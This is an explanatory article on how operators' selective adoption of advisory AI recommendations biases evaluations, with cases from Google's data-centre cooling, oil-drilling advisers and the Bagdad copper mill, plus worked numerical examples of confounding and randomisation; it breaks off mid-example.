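# Selection bias when operators choose which AI control recommendations to follow

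## What is advisory operation, and what should a trial of it measure?

An advisory AI system recommends actions to the people who run a plant, a flight or a medical treatment, and those people decide what to do. These people, called operators here, include control-room staff, flight dispatchers, clinicians, and metallurgists at ore mills such as the Bagdad copper mill in Arizona. Their employers usually judge the system by what happens when operators follow its advice. But operators tend to follow advice when the plant is calm and the advice looks sensible, and to disregard it when something worries them, so the two sets of occasions differ in much more than whether the advice was followed. This is selection bias, and it can make worthless recommendations look good, or good ones look harmful, in a plain comparison of outcomes.

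### From sensor to outcome

In a cooling plant, for example, sensors record temperatures, pump speeds and power draw. A model uses these readings to predict how the plant would respond to various settings, and the software picks the setting with the best predicted result within the plant's safety limits. In *advisory operation*, the software shows the operator this setting as a recommendation. The operator can carry it out as given (adoption), edit it or carry it out late (partial adoption), or reject it. The plant responds to whatever the operator did, and the sensors record an outcome, such as the energy used in the next hour. The adoption rate is the share of recommendations that operators adopt.

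In *closed-loop operation*, the software sends the setting straight to the equipment without a person acting on it, within limits that engineers fix beforehand. The baseline for both modes is *usual practice*, meaning what the operators or the existing controller would have done without AI.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give to industrial plants, uses finer divisions. It distinguishes a model that may only explain, prioritise and suggest checks from one that may propose bounded corrective actions for a human to approve. Both count as advisory operation here, since a person decides either way. Its "constrained autonomous" level, where the model works within a predefined set of actions and an operating envelope, corresponds roughly to closed-loop operation.

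### Why plants begin with advice

An obvious reason to keep AI advisory is that mistakes in a plant can break equipment and hurt people. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and several allied ones, urges owners of critical infrastructure to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. The agencies worry that when a system acts directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing change-management process. NSA (2025) announced the guidance's release on 3 December 2025. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity networks (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), ties the appropriate level of automation to the stakes. Autonomous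 protection of the grid may need fallback and manual modes, while a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation.

Advanced process control, the model-based software that now adjusts many refinery and chemical units around the clock, also went through an advisory stage. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, a post sponsored by an AI vendor in the newsletter itotinsider, dates that stage to roughly the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and reports that most operators overrode the recommendations at first. In the 1990s, the software began adjusting units directly within narrow bounds.

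It is harder to say how common advisory operation is today, because the available surveys count technologies rather than modes of operation. In Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026*, a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, 42 percent reported using machine learning and 18 percent reported "physical AI" or closed-loop systems. These figures suggest that closed loops are a minority, but they don't show how many plants are advisory, and some of the machine learning is surely used only for prediction. According to the sponsored newsletter post, most industrial AI is still at the earlier stage of observing and predicting, and recommendations are just beginning.

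The analyst firm Verdantix, in its *Market Insight* on grid operations, finds that AI is spreading in electricity grid forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control. At the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, the GridOptions tool supplies only context and recommendations, according to *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*. California's grid operator runs AI agents in production that analyse more than 500 requests for next-day outages in under eight minutes each night, but human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro reports this in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, written for the company that built the agents with the grid operator.

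Some AI systems are nevertheless being given more authority to act. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) describes a Honeywell pilot at Borouge's Ruwais facility in which an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. Ford, who writes for Honeywell, presents the pilot as the furthest step so far. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) let a language model act on a simulated chemical plant through a restricted interface that checked every action. The plant stayed within its hard limits in all 39 test episodes, while basic control alone failed in 15 of them. But Alhazmi notes that language models in running plants mostly plan at a level above conventional controllers or diagnose faults without authority to act. So a manager deciding in 2026 whether to close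 the loop will often have only an advisory record as evidence.

### Google's cooling plants, 2016 to 2018

Google went through the whole sequence early, and its staff described the first and last stages. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted a data centre's future power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the team could check a recommended action against the operating limits before anyone tried it.

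People then reviewed the recommendations and entered them by hand. Jim Gao, who led the project and now runs a company that sells such systems, recalls in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that he and the plant operators at a pilot site in Iowa at first thought the AI had learned the wrong thing. They tried its advice because they had already made the trip, and energy use fell. On an ordinary shift, without the project lead there, operators might well not have tried the same advice.

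*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the advisory period taught operators new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gao remembers operators growing tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for instructions. Google therefore moved to direct control, which it announced in August 2018. Every five minutes the AI took a snapshot of the plant, chose actions and sent them to the local control system, which checked them against its own limits and implemented them. Operators could switch the AI off at any time. The arrangement evidently lasted, since Peter Pellerzi, an engineer at the company, says in Google's *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that machine learning has helped run the cooling plants for several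 years, and that people cannot sit at a panel and adjust knobs every two minutes.

The two announcements reported different numbers, and neither measures how much the advice helped in everyday use. Evans and Gao reported a 40 percent reduction in cooling energy and illustrated it with a typical test day, when the team turned the recommendations on and then off. A comparison within one day has the advantage that the building and its equipment stay much the same. But the team chose when to switch, and on a test day people presumably carried out whatever the AI recommended.

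The savings reported in 2018 grew from 12 percent at the launch of direct control to around 30 percent nine months later, relative to a historical baseline from before AI control. Weather, computing load and equipment all change between periods, and so do operators, who by then had picked up new habits from the adviser. The published line was also a trailing twelve-month average for a system that had run for only months, so its early points cannot cover a full year of direct control. That could matter a good deal, because one of the AI's methods was to exploit cold winter conditions. The savings were probably real and large, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the climb from 12 to 30 percent came from a better controller. This is one reason why later cooling trials alternated days between the AI and usual practice.

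The 40 percent figure for advice and the 30 percent figure for direct control don't show that advice worked better. Google deliberately limited the 2018 direct-control system to a narrower range of settings, and the two percentages come from different comparisons.

### Three effects that a trial could measure

Every such number depends on a comparison that nobody can make directly. Each situation has one outcome if the operator carries out the recommendation and another if the operator sticks to usual practice. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the recommendation in that situation is the difference between them. Only one can be observed, because the operator cannot both change the setting at three o'clock on a given day and leave it alone.

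Replaying old data can show what a controller would have advised in realistic conditions, but not what would have happened if the plant had followed that advice. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) presents an "advisor mode" test for plants where raw materials vary too much for anyone to repeat a batch. The new controller runs alongside a recorded batch. At each step, it receives the recorded state and computes a recommendation. The test then moves on to the next recorded state, which resulted from what the plant actually did.

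Because individual effects can't be observed, trials estimate averages, and the result depends heavily on which situations are averaged. The invented cooling plant below runs for 100 hours and receives one recommendation per hour. The table shows both potential outcomes, though only one could be observed in any given hour at a real plant.

| Situation | Hours | Energy per hour, usual practice | Energy per hour, recommendation carried out | Do operators adopt? |
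|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, steady weather | 40 | 100 kWh | 90 kWh | Yes |
| Warm afternoons | 40 | 120 kWh | 115 kWh | No |
| Chiller restarts | 20 | 130 kWh | 160 kWh | No |

*The effect of offering advice* compares the same plant with and without the adviser, whatever the operators do with the recommendations. Operators save 10 kWh in each of the 40 cool hours and change nothing in the other 60, so the adviser saves 400 kWh over 100 hours, or 4 kWh per hour. A manager deciding whether to keep the adviser should weigh this saving against the licence fee and the operators' time, which was a serious burden at Google.

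*The effect of following advice where operators chose to follow it* covers only the cool hours and is 10 kWh per hour. Operators can use it to judge whether they are right to trust the kind of advice they already accept, but it gives them no reason to start accepting the kind they reject.

*The effect of carrying out every recommendation* includes the hours in which operators rejected the advice. The plant would save 400 kWh in cool weather and 200 kWh on warm afternoons but use an extra 600 kWh during chiller restarts, for a net saving of zero. This number is relevant to deciding whether to close the loop. A manager who automated the plant because of the 10 kWh figure would lose the 4 kWh that the adviser had been delivering.

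The ranking can also go the other way. If the recommendation made no difference during restarts, carrying out every recommendation would save 6 kWh per hour, and the operators' caution on warm afternoons would be costing the plant money. Data from the adopted hours can't distinguish these two plants.

People sometimes improve results by rejecting recommendations. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports that, in a hiring experiment, offering subjects a predictive algorithm's recommendations raised their share of correct decisions from about 70 percent to about 76 percent. Subjects frequently and correctly overrode the algorithm on engineering candidates. When the recommendations were redesigned to complement human judgement, people with advice did better than both people alone and the algorithm alone. Experimental hiring decisions are very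 different from control-room decisions, but the result shows that following every recommendation isn't necessarily best.

A perfect estimate of the effect of carrying out every recommendation would still only approximate the effect of closed-loop operation, because each action changes the plant's state before the next recommendation. The closed-loop system may also differ from the advisory one, as Google's did when it began making decisions every five minutes within a narrower range.

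### Confounding and randomisation

Suppose the manager of the invented plant has only its log, and compares hours when operators adopted the recommendation with hours when they didn't. The adopted hours used 90 kWh on average and the others about 123, an apparent saving of about 33 kWh per hour. That is more than three times the true effect in the adopted hours. Most of the difference comes from the weather, because these operators accept advice when it is cool, and cool weather lowers energy use whether or not they do. A factor that affects both adoption and outcome is a *confounder*.

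Randomisation removes the link because, if a coin toss decides in which hours the operator sees a recommendation, cool hours, warm afternoons and chiller restarts turn up in similar proportions with and without the offer, as do conditions nobody recorded. Over a long enough trial, the hours with an offer would average 110 kWh and those without one 114 kWh. The 4 kWh difference is the effect of offering advice, assuming that one hour's advice does not alter usual practice in the next. Google's operators would have violated that assumption because they learned to spread the load. Once they did this unprompted, the hours without an offer would improve too, and the measured difference would shrink even though the advice had helped.

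Randomly choosing when to offer a recommendation leaves the operator in charge, so the design can be used where the law or safety rules require a human decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses this design, randomising which cases come with an AI recommendation while a person decides all of them. The trial never lets the AI act alone, so for that case the method gives only a range within which the difference in performance must lie. A trial at the cooling plant would have the same limit. It would recover the 4 kWh but could not reveal the 160 kWh in the last row of the table, because operators refuse the recommended settings at every chiller restart.

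## Why is it wrong to compare accepted recommendations with rejected ones?

In the invented cooling plant's log, comparing accepted recommendations with rejected ones gives an apparent saving of about 33 kWh per hour. The true saving is 10 kWh per hour in the adopted hours and zero over all hours. The error has two parts.

### Two gaps between the log and the truth

Each hour has two potential outcomes. $Y_1$ is its energy use if the recommendation is carried out, and $Y_0$ is its energy use under usual practice. Let $D$ be 1 if the operator adopts the recommendation and 0 if not. Then $E[Y_1 \mid D=1]$ is the average of $Y_1$ over the hours when the operator adopts the recommendation.

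The log contains $Y_1$ for the adopted hours and $Y_0$ for the rejected ones. To find out what their difference measures, subtract and add $E[Y_0 \mid D=1]$, the energy that the adopted hours would have used under usual practice:

$$E[Y_1 \mid D=1]-E[Y_0 \mid D=0] = E[Y_1-Y_0 \mid D=1] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid D=1]-E[Y_0 \mid D=0]\big)$$

The difference between adopted and rejected hours equals the effect of the advice in the adopted hours, plus the difference that would have existed if nobody had followed any advice. Textbooks use the term *selection bias* only for this last difference. At the cooling plant, the adopted hours would have averaged 100 kWh under usual practice, and the rejected hours averaged 123.3. The selection bias is therefore −23.3 kWh, and adding the true effect of −10 gives the −33.3 in the log (negative numbers are savings). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls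 the raw difference the "prima facie" effect and warns that its bias can be arbitrarily large without randomisation.

The effect in the adopted hours can also differ from the effect over all hours. If $p$ is the adoption rate, the overall effect is $p$ times the effect in the adopted hours plus $1-p$ times the effect in the rejected ones. Rearranging gives

$$E[Y_1-Y_0 \mid D=1] = E[Y_1-Y_0] + (1-p)\big(E[Y_1-Y_0 \mid D=1]-E[Y_1-Y_0 \mid D=0]\big)$$

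The last term, which can be called the *benefit gap*, is the share of recommendations that operators reject, multiplied by the average effect of the adopted recommendations minus that of the rejected ones. At the cooling plant, carrying out the rejected recommendations would have increased energy use by an average of 6.7 kWh per hour, so the benefit gap is 0.6 × (−10 − 6.7), or −10 kWh, which accounts for the entire saving in the adopted hours.

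A benefit gap is likely wherever people can tell good advice from bad. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines call workers at a child welfare agency who used a risk-scoring tool. They were less likely to follow the tool when a glitch made it show the wrong score, probably in part because they could still look up the correct information in the agency's data system. So the advice they followed was presumably better than the tool's average advice.

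The two gaps can have opposite signs. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter of economist Scott Cunningham's textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, describes a hypothetical doctor who knows exactly how long each of ten patients would live with and without a ventilator. Ventilating all ten would add an average of 0.6 years of life. The doctor ventilates only the five patients who would benefit, and they gain an average of 4.4 years. But without ventilators, these five would have lived an average of 4.8 years less than the other five, so they still live 0.4 years less. Comparing the two groups therefore makes ventilators look harmful, even though the doctor chose correctly for every patient.

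Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. When Cunningham simulates 100,000 patients, the raw difference is 0.24 years, while the true average effect is 0.59. If the advice worked equally well everywhere, there would be no gap in benefit between accepted and rejected cases, but the selection bias would remain, as Cunningham notes in an earlier version of the chapter, Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*.

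### Worthless advice that looks good, and useful advice that looks bad

Suppose a plant runs for 600 calm hours and 400 disturbed hours. Under usual practice, it uses 100 units of energy in each calm hour and 120 in each disturbed hour. In one version, the advice has no effect on energy use, and operators follow it in 80 percent of calm hours and 20 percent of disturbed hours, perhaps because they feel safer experimenting when little is going on. In the other, the advice saves 5 units in each hour that operators follow it, but they turn to it mainly when they are in trouble, so they follow it in 20 percent of calm hours and 80 percent of disturbed hours.

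| | Worthless advice, adopted mostly in calm hours | Useful advice, adopted mostly in disturbed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted hours | 480 calm, 80 disturbed | 120 calm, 320 disturbed |
| Average energy, adopted hours | 102.9 | 109.5 |
| Rejected hours | 120 calm, 320 disturbed | 480 calm, 80 disturbed |
| Average energy, rejected hours | 114.5 | 102.9 |
| Apparent effect of advice | −11.7 | +6.7 |
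| True effect of advice | 0 | −5 |
| Selection bias | −11.7 | +11.7 |

A manager who trusted the log would conclude that the worthless advice produces a 10 percent saving and that the useful advice wastes energy. The adoption rate would do little to reveal the mistake, since it is 56 percent in one plant and 44 percent in the other.

The bias depends on how much more energy disturbed hours use and how much more common they are among rejected hours than adopted ones. Disturbed hours use 20 units more than calm ones, and in the plant with worthless advice they make up 73 percent of the rejected hours but 14 percent of the adopted hours. Multiplying 20 by the difference of about 58 percentage points gives a bias of 11.7 units per hour. There would be no bias if disturbances did not affect energy use, or if operators adopted advice equally often in both conditions. If disturbed hours used 200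 units instead of 120, the worthless advice would seem to save 58 units per hour.

A real effect can also be hidden in the log. If the useful advice saved 11.7 units instead of 5, adopted and rejected hours would use the same energy. Causal Inference: The Mixtape compares this kind of situation to a sailor who turns the rudder to offset each gust of wind. The boat goes straight, so someone who couldn't see the wind might think the rudder was broken. Similarly, when an operator uses recommended settings to hold a plant steady through disturbances, the log may make the settings appear to have no effect.

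In this example, comparing accepted with rejected recommendations separately for calm and disturbed hours would give the right answer, because nothing else affects both adoption and energy use. In running plants, other factors also affect both.

### What leads operators to adopt advice

Some of the most candid accounts of who follows advice come from oil drilling. A driller sets the weight on the drill bit and how fast it turns, among other things. These settings affect how quickly the bit drills and whether it whirls sideways or alternately sticks and slips, both of which damage it. Engineers from ExxonMobil and the data company Pason described one advisory system in *Challenges and Lessons of Implementing a Real-Time Drilling Advisory System* (Journal of Petroleum Technology, 2018). The system mainly recommends settings on a screen in the driller's cabin, but it can also control the equipment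 directly.

**Plant state** probably has the most influence on whether operators follow a recommendation, and the two-version example shows that it can bias the comparison in either direction. *Addressing Challenges in Rig-Based Drilling Advisory System Deployment*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, describes an adviser built by the oil producer Apache that suggests a change when it detects a drilling problem. One site supervisor asked that the software ignore mild stick-slip in a short section. If drillers generally act on serious problems and let mild ones pass, they follow the advice in the worst stretches of rock, which makes the advice look harmful. Evaluations of hospital sepsis alerts have a similar problem, because clinicians respond faster to some patients than to others.

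Operators also notice conditions that the software misses. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* models such private information as an unobserved confounder. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) mentions warehouse workers who packed some orders in smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because the algorithm ignored that some items fold or compress. In a log, overriding the algorithm would seem to save cardboard, but the workers could use smaller boxes only for soft goods. Flight dispatchers likewise decline plans because of conditions that may affect the flight whichever plan they use.

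**Workload** matters because it takes time to consider a recommendation. The same work on human-AI complementarity cites Snyder, Keppler and Leider's finding that workers' compliance with an algorithm varies with how busy a service system is. If operators ignore advice when they are busy, and busy hours go badly anyway, the advice looks more effective than it is. Control rooms crowded with screens make this more likely, and Drilling Contractor's *Apache deploys data aggregation technology to enable data-driven decisions, reduce drilling costs* reports that some drillers' cabins have as many as seven.

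But a heavy workload can also make people rely on the software. Todd Benson, who heads a company that sells advice on steering the drill bit, told the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) that drilling is too fast for people to keep up with the calculations. If they use the adviser mostly during these demanding stretches, the adviser will look worse than it is.

**Operator skill** improves results with or without advice, so the direction of the bias depends on whether skilled operators follow recommendations more or less often than their colleagues. Either could have happened at Apache. *Slipping Past Human Barriers to Change*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reports that some site supervisors saw the system as a chance to improve their rig's performance and learn something, while others saw it as a test of their control over the operation and resisted. If the curious supervisors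 also ran the better rigs, the system would look more effective than it was. If the resisters were the best drillers and preferred their own methods, it would look less effective than it was. Conscientiousness can bias the comparison as skill does, much as patients who faithfully take a placebo tend to do better than those who don't.

One Apache driller had never tried the program because he was afraid he would break something. After reassurance and training, he became a regular user. Comparing his results before and after would capture the effect of the training as well as the advice.

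How easy a recommendation is to carry out can bias the comparison in two ways. Simple adjustments close to normal settings are easy to adopt and probably have small effects, so their results may not show how much the rejected recommendations would have helped or harmed. Operators can fit in time-consuming changes more easily when the plant is quiet, which makes those changes look more effective than they are.

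An engineer who led a late-1980s project to speed up drilling told Hart Energy about both obstacles. The software guided the driller through a test at three rotary speeds and recorded how fast the bit advanced as the weight on it fell. It then showed graphs to help the driller choose the best settings. Half the tests were inconclusive, but the rest led to faster drilling, and overall the software cut rotating hours by 20 percent. Drillers still complained that it was finicky, took too long and showed them what they already knew. The best weights were often outside the range used before, and crews paid by the day had more reason to fear breaking a bit than to want a faster well.

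If an operator makes only two of the three changes in a recommendation, the analyst has to decide whether that counts as following it. Sorting cases by the number of changes made doesn't remove selection bias, because whatever made the operator stop at two may also have affected the outcome. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that comparing groups one step apart, such as two changes against one, gives the effect of the extra step among those who took it plus a selection bias specific to that comparison.

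The comparison can mislead, usually because operators begin a recommended change, see the temperature climb and reverse it. If the analyst counts these hours as rejections, harm that the recommendation caused is counted against rejecting it, and the advice looks better than it is. Slow changes are especially prone to this error because operators complete them only when nothing goes wrong on the way. Counting every attempt as adoption avoids the error, but the measured effect then partly reflects settings that the AI never recommended.

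**Late recording** can create an apparent effect even if operators carry out every recommendation. Suppose the advice does nothing, and by chance half the hours use 95 units of energy and half use 105. Operators fill in the log at the end of each hour and mark the recommendation as accepted in 80 percent of the 95-unit hours and 20 percent of the 105-unit hours. The "accepted" hours will average 97 units and the others 103. The outcome influences what operators record, so the difference appears even without a confounder. An operator who dislikes the software could instead mark more of the high-energy hours as accepted, which would make the advice look harmful.

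Automatic records of what was recommended and what the equipment did are much harder to distort in this way. Ariel Torre of Precision Drilling told SPE that, with the steering advisers, everyone monitoring a well can see the difference between the two as it happens.

### Agreement is not adoption

Even a perfect record of settings cannot show whether a recommendation changed what the operator did. If the operator would have chosen the same setting anyway, following the advice has no effect in that hour. Counting such hours as adopted dilutes the measured effect. It can also add selection bias, because operators and software probably agree most often in routine conditions.

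People often seem to accept recommendations that they already agreed with. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 participants chose a pension portfolio before and after receiving an AI recommendation. How close their final choice was to the recommendation depended mostly on how close their first choice had been. Each additional unit of distance before the recommendation was associated with 0.925 additional units afterwards. Someone who saw only the final portfolios could easily mistake people who already agreed with the AI for people who had followed its advice.

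One remedy is to ask people for their own decision before showing them the AI's recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counted acceptance only when the initial decision had differed from the recommendation. For datasets without an initial decision, the paper estimated it by comparing people who had received advice with a control group who had not. Control rooms rarely have either initial decisions or a control group.

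Experience makes the distinction even less clear. Trainers for Apache's adviser observed that after a few days with it, most drillers could predict what it would suggest when they ran into trouble. A driller may then match the recommendation without ever looking at the screen, possibly because of what he learned from the software.

Adoption also changes over time in less helpful ways. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) considers people who come to rely on an algorithm too much, people who tire of its alerts, and people who gradually learn when to trust it. In each case, the date can become a confounder. If trust grows from summer to winter, for example, a disproportionate share of a cooling plant's adopted hours will be in cold weather. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with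 such changes.

### Comparing crews and shifts

Comparing high-adoption shifts with low-adoption shifts can also produce selection bias. No operator chooses a shift's adoption rate hour by hour, and calm and disturbed hours may average out over a shift, but the same formula applies, with $D$ now indicating a high-adoption shift. The selection bias is then the difference in outcomes that would have existed between the shifts if neither had received any advice.

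That difference is often substantial. Jim Oberkircher, who directed an association of directional drillers (the people who steer the bit), told SPE that day-shift and night-shift drillers get measurably different results. Benson worried that such differences could hide the benefits of other small improvements.

Extrapolating from differences between shifts can magnify the error. Suppose the advice has no effect on energy use. The day shift adopts 80 percent of it and uses 106 units of energy per hour. The night shift adopts 20 percent and uses 109, because its operators are less experienced. An analyst who divides the 3-unit difference by the 60-point difference in adoption will conclude that each adopted recommendation saves 5 units.

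Carefully matching the physical conditions does not remove selection bias. Helmerich & Payne's *Head-to-Head Comparison Proves Significant Gains in Drilling Performance* (2022) compares four wells drilled with the company's steering adviser to four drilled without it. The wells were within a mile of each other, in nearly identical rock and with similar equipment, and the wells that used the adviser were somewhat harder to drill. This is much better than comparing unrelated wells, but the company does not say how it chose which wells and crews would use the adviser. With only four wells on each side, one exceptional crew could also account for much of the difference in performance.

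Comparisons with the past have similar weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence increases drilling efficiency, certainty* (Kozak, Alcala and colleagues, 2021) reports that an AI-advised crew drilled 30 percent faster than the field's historical performance. The crew also changed the drilling settings at least three times as often as on a typical job, so some of the gain may have come from closer attention. In the late-1980s project, use of the software declined when intense engineering oversight stopped, and performance then fell and became more variable. The software may well have caused the earlier gains, but the engineers' presence could have improved both its use and the drilling.

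Apache measured its adviser's benefit by comparing wells drilled before and after deployment. Its engineers had learned that drillers used the system less when engineers did not encourage it, and the rollout included training in the physics of drilling. The encouragement and training reached the rigs together with the software, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The Journal of Petroleum Technology later reported that the adviser reached full adoption after eight years. This left even fewer opportunities to compare it with drilling done without it during the same period.

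## How does selective adoption hide or inflate the merit of counterintuitive strategies?

Adoption is selective when it depends on the situation, the operator or the kind of recommendation. This distorts the record most for *counterintuitive recommendations*, which contradict what experienced operators expect to work. Operators seldom accept them, and when they do, the circumstances tend to be unusual. For example, the staff of a copper mill in Arizona followed an AI system's plausible advice for weeks, with little benefit, before they tried the recommendation they liked least.

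### The Bagdad copper mill, 2018

Early in 2018, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan was planning a $200 million expansion of the mill at its Bagdad mine, which grinds ore and concentrates the copper in it. Then the copper price fell, and the company tried to get more output from its existing equipment. Staff and consultants trained a model on three years of operating data, according to *Inside a mining company’s AI transformation*, a case study by McKinsey, the consultancy that worked on the project. The mill had used one recipe for its 42 control settings, but the data indicated seven distinct types of ore. The team estimated that adjusting the settings for each type could raise copper production by 10 percent or more.

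By early September, the team had a working adviser called TROI, which recommended settings once per 12-hour shift. Engineers, operators and metallurgists met to decide what to do with each set of recommendations. Some early recommendations resulted from flaws in TROI's logic or faulty sensor data, which the team corrected. The recommendations became more plausible and the staff began to follow them, but many brought little or no improvement. In mid-October, the mill was still far from the 10 percent.

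TROI also kept recommending that the mill take in more ore per minute, and the staff resisted. They had long maintained a minimum stockpile of ore in front of the mill because they believed the mill would run badly with less, and running it faster would shrink the pile. Nobody really knew whether the minimum helped, and the staff couldn't find out as long as they stuck to it.

Justin Cross, the site's general manager, and Cory Stevens, a company vice president, decided to act on the recommendation anyway. On 19 October, a technician sped up the conveyors that feed the mill. Copper production rose 5 percent right away, and the mill kept running even when the stockpile fell below the old minimum. It held the faster pace for weeks without losing efficiency. By early December, metallurgists were accepting more than 80 percent of TROI's recommendations, and the mill processed 10 percent more ore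 per day in the fourth quarter than in the third.

If the company had judged TROI in mid-October by the recommendations staff had followed, it would probably have concluded that the adviser was barely worth having.

### How much of the gain came from the advice?

This is a before-and-after comparison at one mill, reported by a firm that sells such projects. A 5 percent jump is hard to interpret without knowing how much output normally varies with the ore. Slow changes such as the season can't explain a jump on the day the conveyors sped up. But a later account, McKinsey Quarterly's *Freeport-McMoRan turns data into value*, reports that copper production rose by 5 percent over "the next several months", and doesn't mention the staff's resistance. If the gain built up over months, slow changes become a much more plausible explanation.

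A bigger problem is that the mine changed its operations at the same time as the mill changed its feed rate. Cross asked the mine to produce as much as it could and promised its operators that nobody would blame them for extra costs or breakdowns. They used more explosives, let trucks queue at the crusher despite a long-standing directive against it, and fed the crusher as much rock as it would take. Extra ore would mostly have added to the stockpile if the mill had kept its old pace, and the faster mill would eventually have run out of ore if the mine had not produced more. Much of the gain therefore depended on both changes, and there is no single correct way to divide it between TROI's advice and the mine's effort. Heavier blasting can also break rock into smaller pieces, which are easier to grind, so some of the gain may have had nothing to do with the advice.

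The 5 percent also counts only copper, not the explosives, the waiting trucks or the wear on the crusher. The team's mandate was to maximise copper production at a reasonable cost, whereas McKinsey describes TROI's algorithms as searching for the settings that would produce the most copper. Judging a recommendation by the quantity the AI maximises can't reveal a *mis-specified objective*, meaning a goal that leaves out or distorts something the owners care about. Bagdad's owners were evidently happy with the trade-off, but the production figure would have been just as high if they had been losing money on it.

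The quarterly figures are even harder to attribute. Metallurgists and operators had begun competing with TROI by guessing its next settings and applying them first. Freeport-McMoRan's *Form 10-K* for 2019 credits the pilot's success to data science, machine learning and "integrated functional teams" together. In notes for a community meeting, Freeport-McMoRan (2019) listed a new flotation plant among the equipment to be commissioned at Bagdad that year, so comparisons that run far into 2019 may also include its effect.

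The clearest jump in throughput came from a TROI recommendation that staff had been refusing, and it came before they were accepting 80 percent of the rest. This order of events casts doubt on the claim in a Harvard student essay, *Freeport pioneers data analytics in the mining industry to drive operational performance*, that the 10 percent increase in throughput came from metallurgists adopting most of TROI's recommendations.

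The recommendation to speed up was probably a good one. The staff feared that the mill would falter if the stockpile fell below the minimum, but it ran without faltering when that happened, which counts against the rule regardless of what else changed. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and the 5 percent shouldn't be read as TROI's contribution.

### How refusals hide good advice

Suppose an adviser issues 1,000 recommendations. Most are ordinary and worth 1 unit each, but 100 are counterintuitive and worth 10.

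| Kind of recommendation | Issued | Gain from each | Adopted | Total gain obtained | Total gain missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 1 | 810 (90%) | 810 | 90 |
| Counterintuitive | 100 | 10 | 5 (5%) | 50 | 950 |

The adopted recommendations are worth an average of 860 ÷ 815, or 1.06 units each, while carrying out the whole strategy would be worth 1.9 units per recommendation. An analyst who judges the strategy by its adopted recommendations will therefore underestimate it, even after removing all selection bias and measuring the effect of every adopted recommendation perfectly. This is the benefit gap from the previous section with the opposite sign. Operators at the invented cooling plant avoided harm by rejecting advice, whereas these operators lose an average of 5.6 units with each recommendation they reject.

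Analysing the counterintuitive recommendations separately would give the right answer on average here, but there are only five cases. If the measured gain typically varies by 20 units from one case to the next, the average of five cases has a standard error of about 9 units, so a true gain of 10 would be hard to tell from zero. The average of the 810 ordinary cases, where the advice hardly matters, has a standard error of only 0.7 units.

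Accepted advice often yields little, which isn't surprising. Plausible recommendations tend to lie close to usual practice, and when experienced people have tuned a plant for years, there may not be much left to gain near the settings they already use. Some advisory software is also designed to stay near those settings. *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* describes software that has advised the oil-sands company Suncor Energy since January 2019, and that looks for higher throughput while keeping the plant near its historical behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that learns from past data is least reliable under conditions the plant has never run in, and the estimated benefit is still tens of millions of dollars a year. But software built this way would rarely propose anything like running below Bagdad's minimum stockpile.

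Developers can make the problem worse by treating rejections as errors. At Bagdad, metallurgists typed in their reasons for rejecting settings, and the team reviewed these notes daily as it revised TROI. This was useful when the cause was a broken sensor. But if developers "fix" every recommendation that staff dislike, the recommendations will drift towards what the staff already believe, and the rising acceptance rate will look like progress. It is hard to say how much of TROI's 80 percent acceptance rate came from better advice and how much from more conventional advice. The metallurgists did sometimes apply doubtful settings to see what would happen, which must have helped.

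Operators can also make bold advice look less effective by editing it. Suppose that in 20 of the 95 refused cases, they had instead made half the recommended change and gained only 2 units each time, because most of the benefit appears near the full change. If the analyst counts these cases as adopted, the average gain from counterintuitive advice falls from 10 units to 3.6. A strategy with several parts is especially easy to spoil this way. If Bagdad had sped up the mill but not the mine, the stockpile might have run out, and TROI would probably have got the blame.

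### Do people refuse good advice because it looks wrong?

At a real plant, it is hard to know whether refused advice was good. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by building a game whose best strategy they could compute. The player manages a virtual kitchen and assigns chopping, cooking and plating to workers of different speeds, aiming to produce four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12. After two rounds the chef leaves, and the player has four more rounds with only the other two.

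Without the chef, the best possible time is 34 steps, which requires the server to cook two of the burgers. This looks wrong to players, who have just learned to keep the server away from cooking. It works because the server and the sous-chef can cook at the same time.

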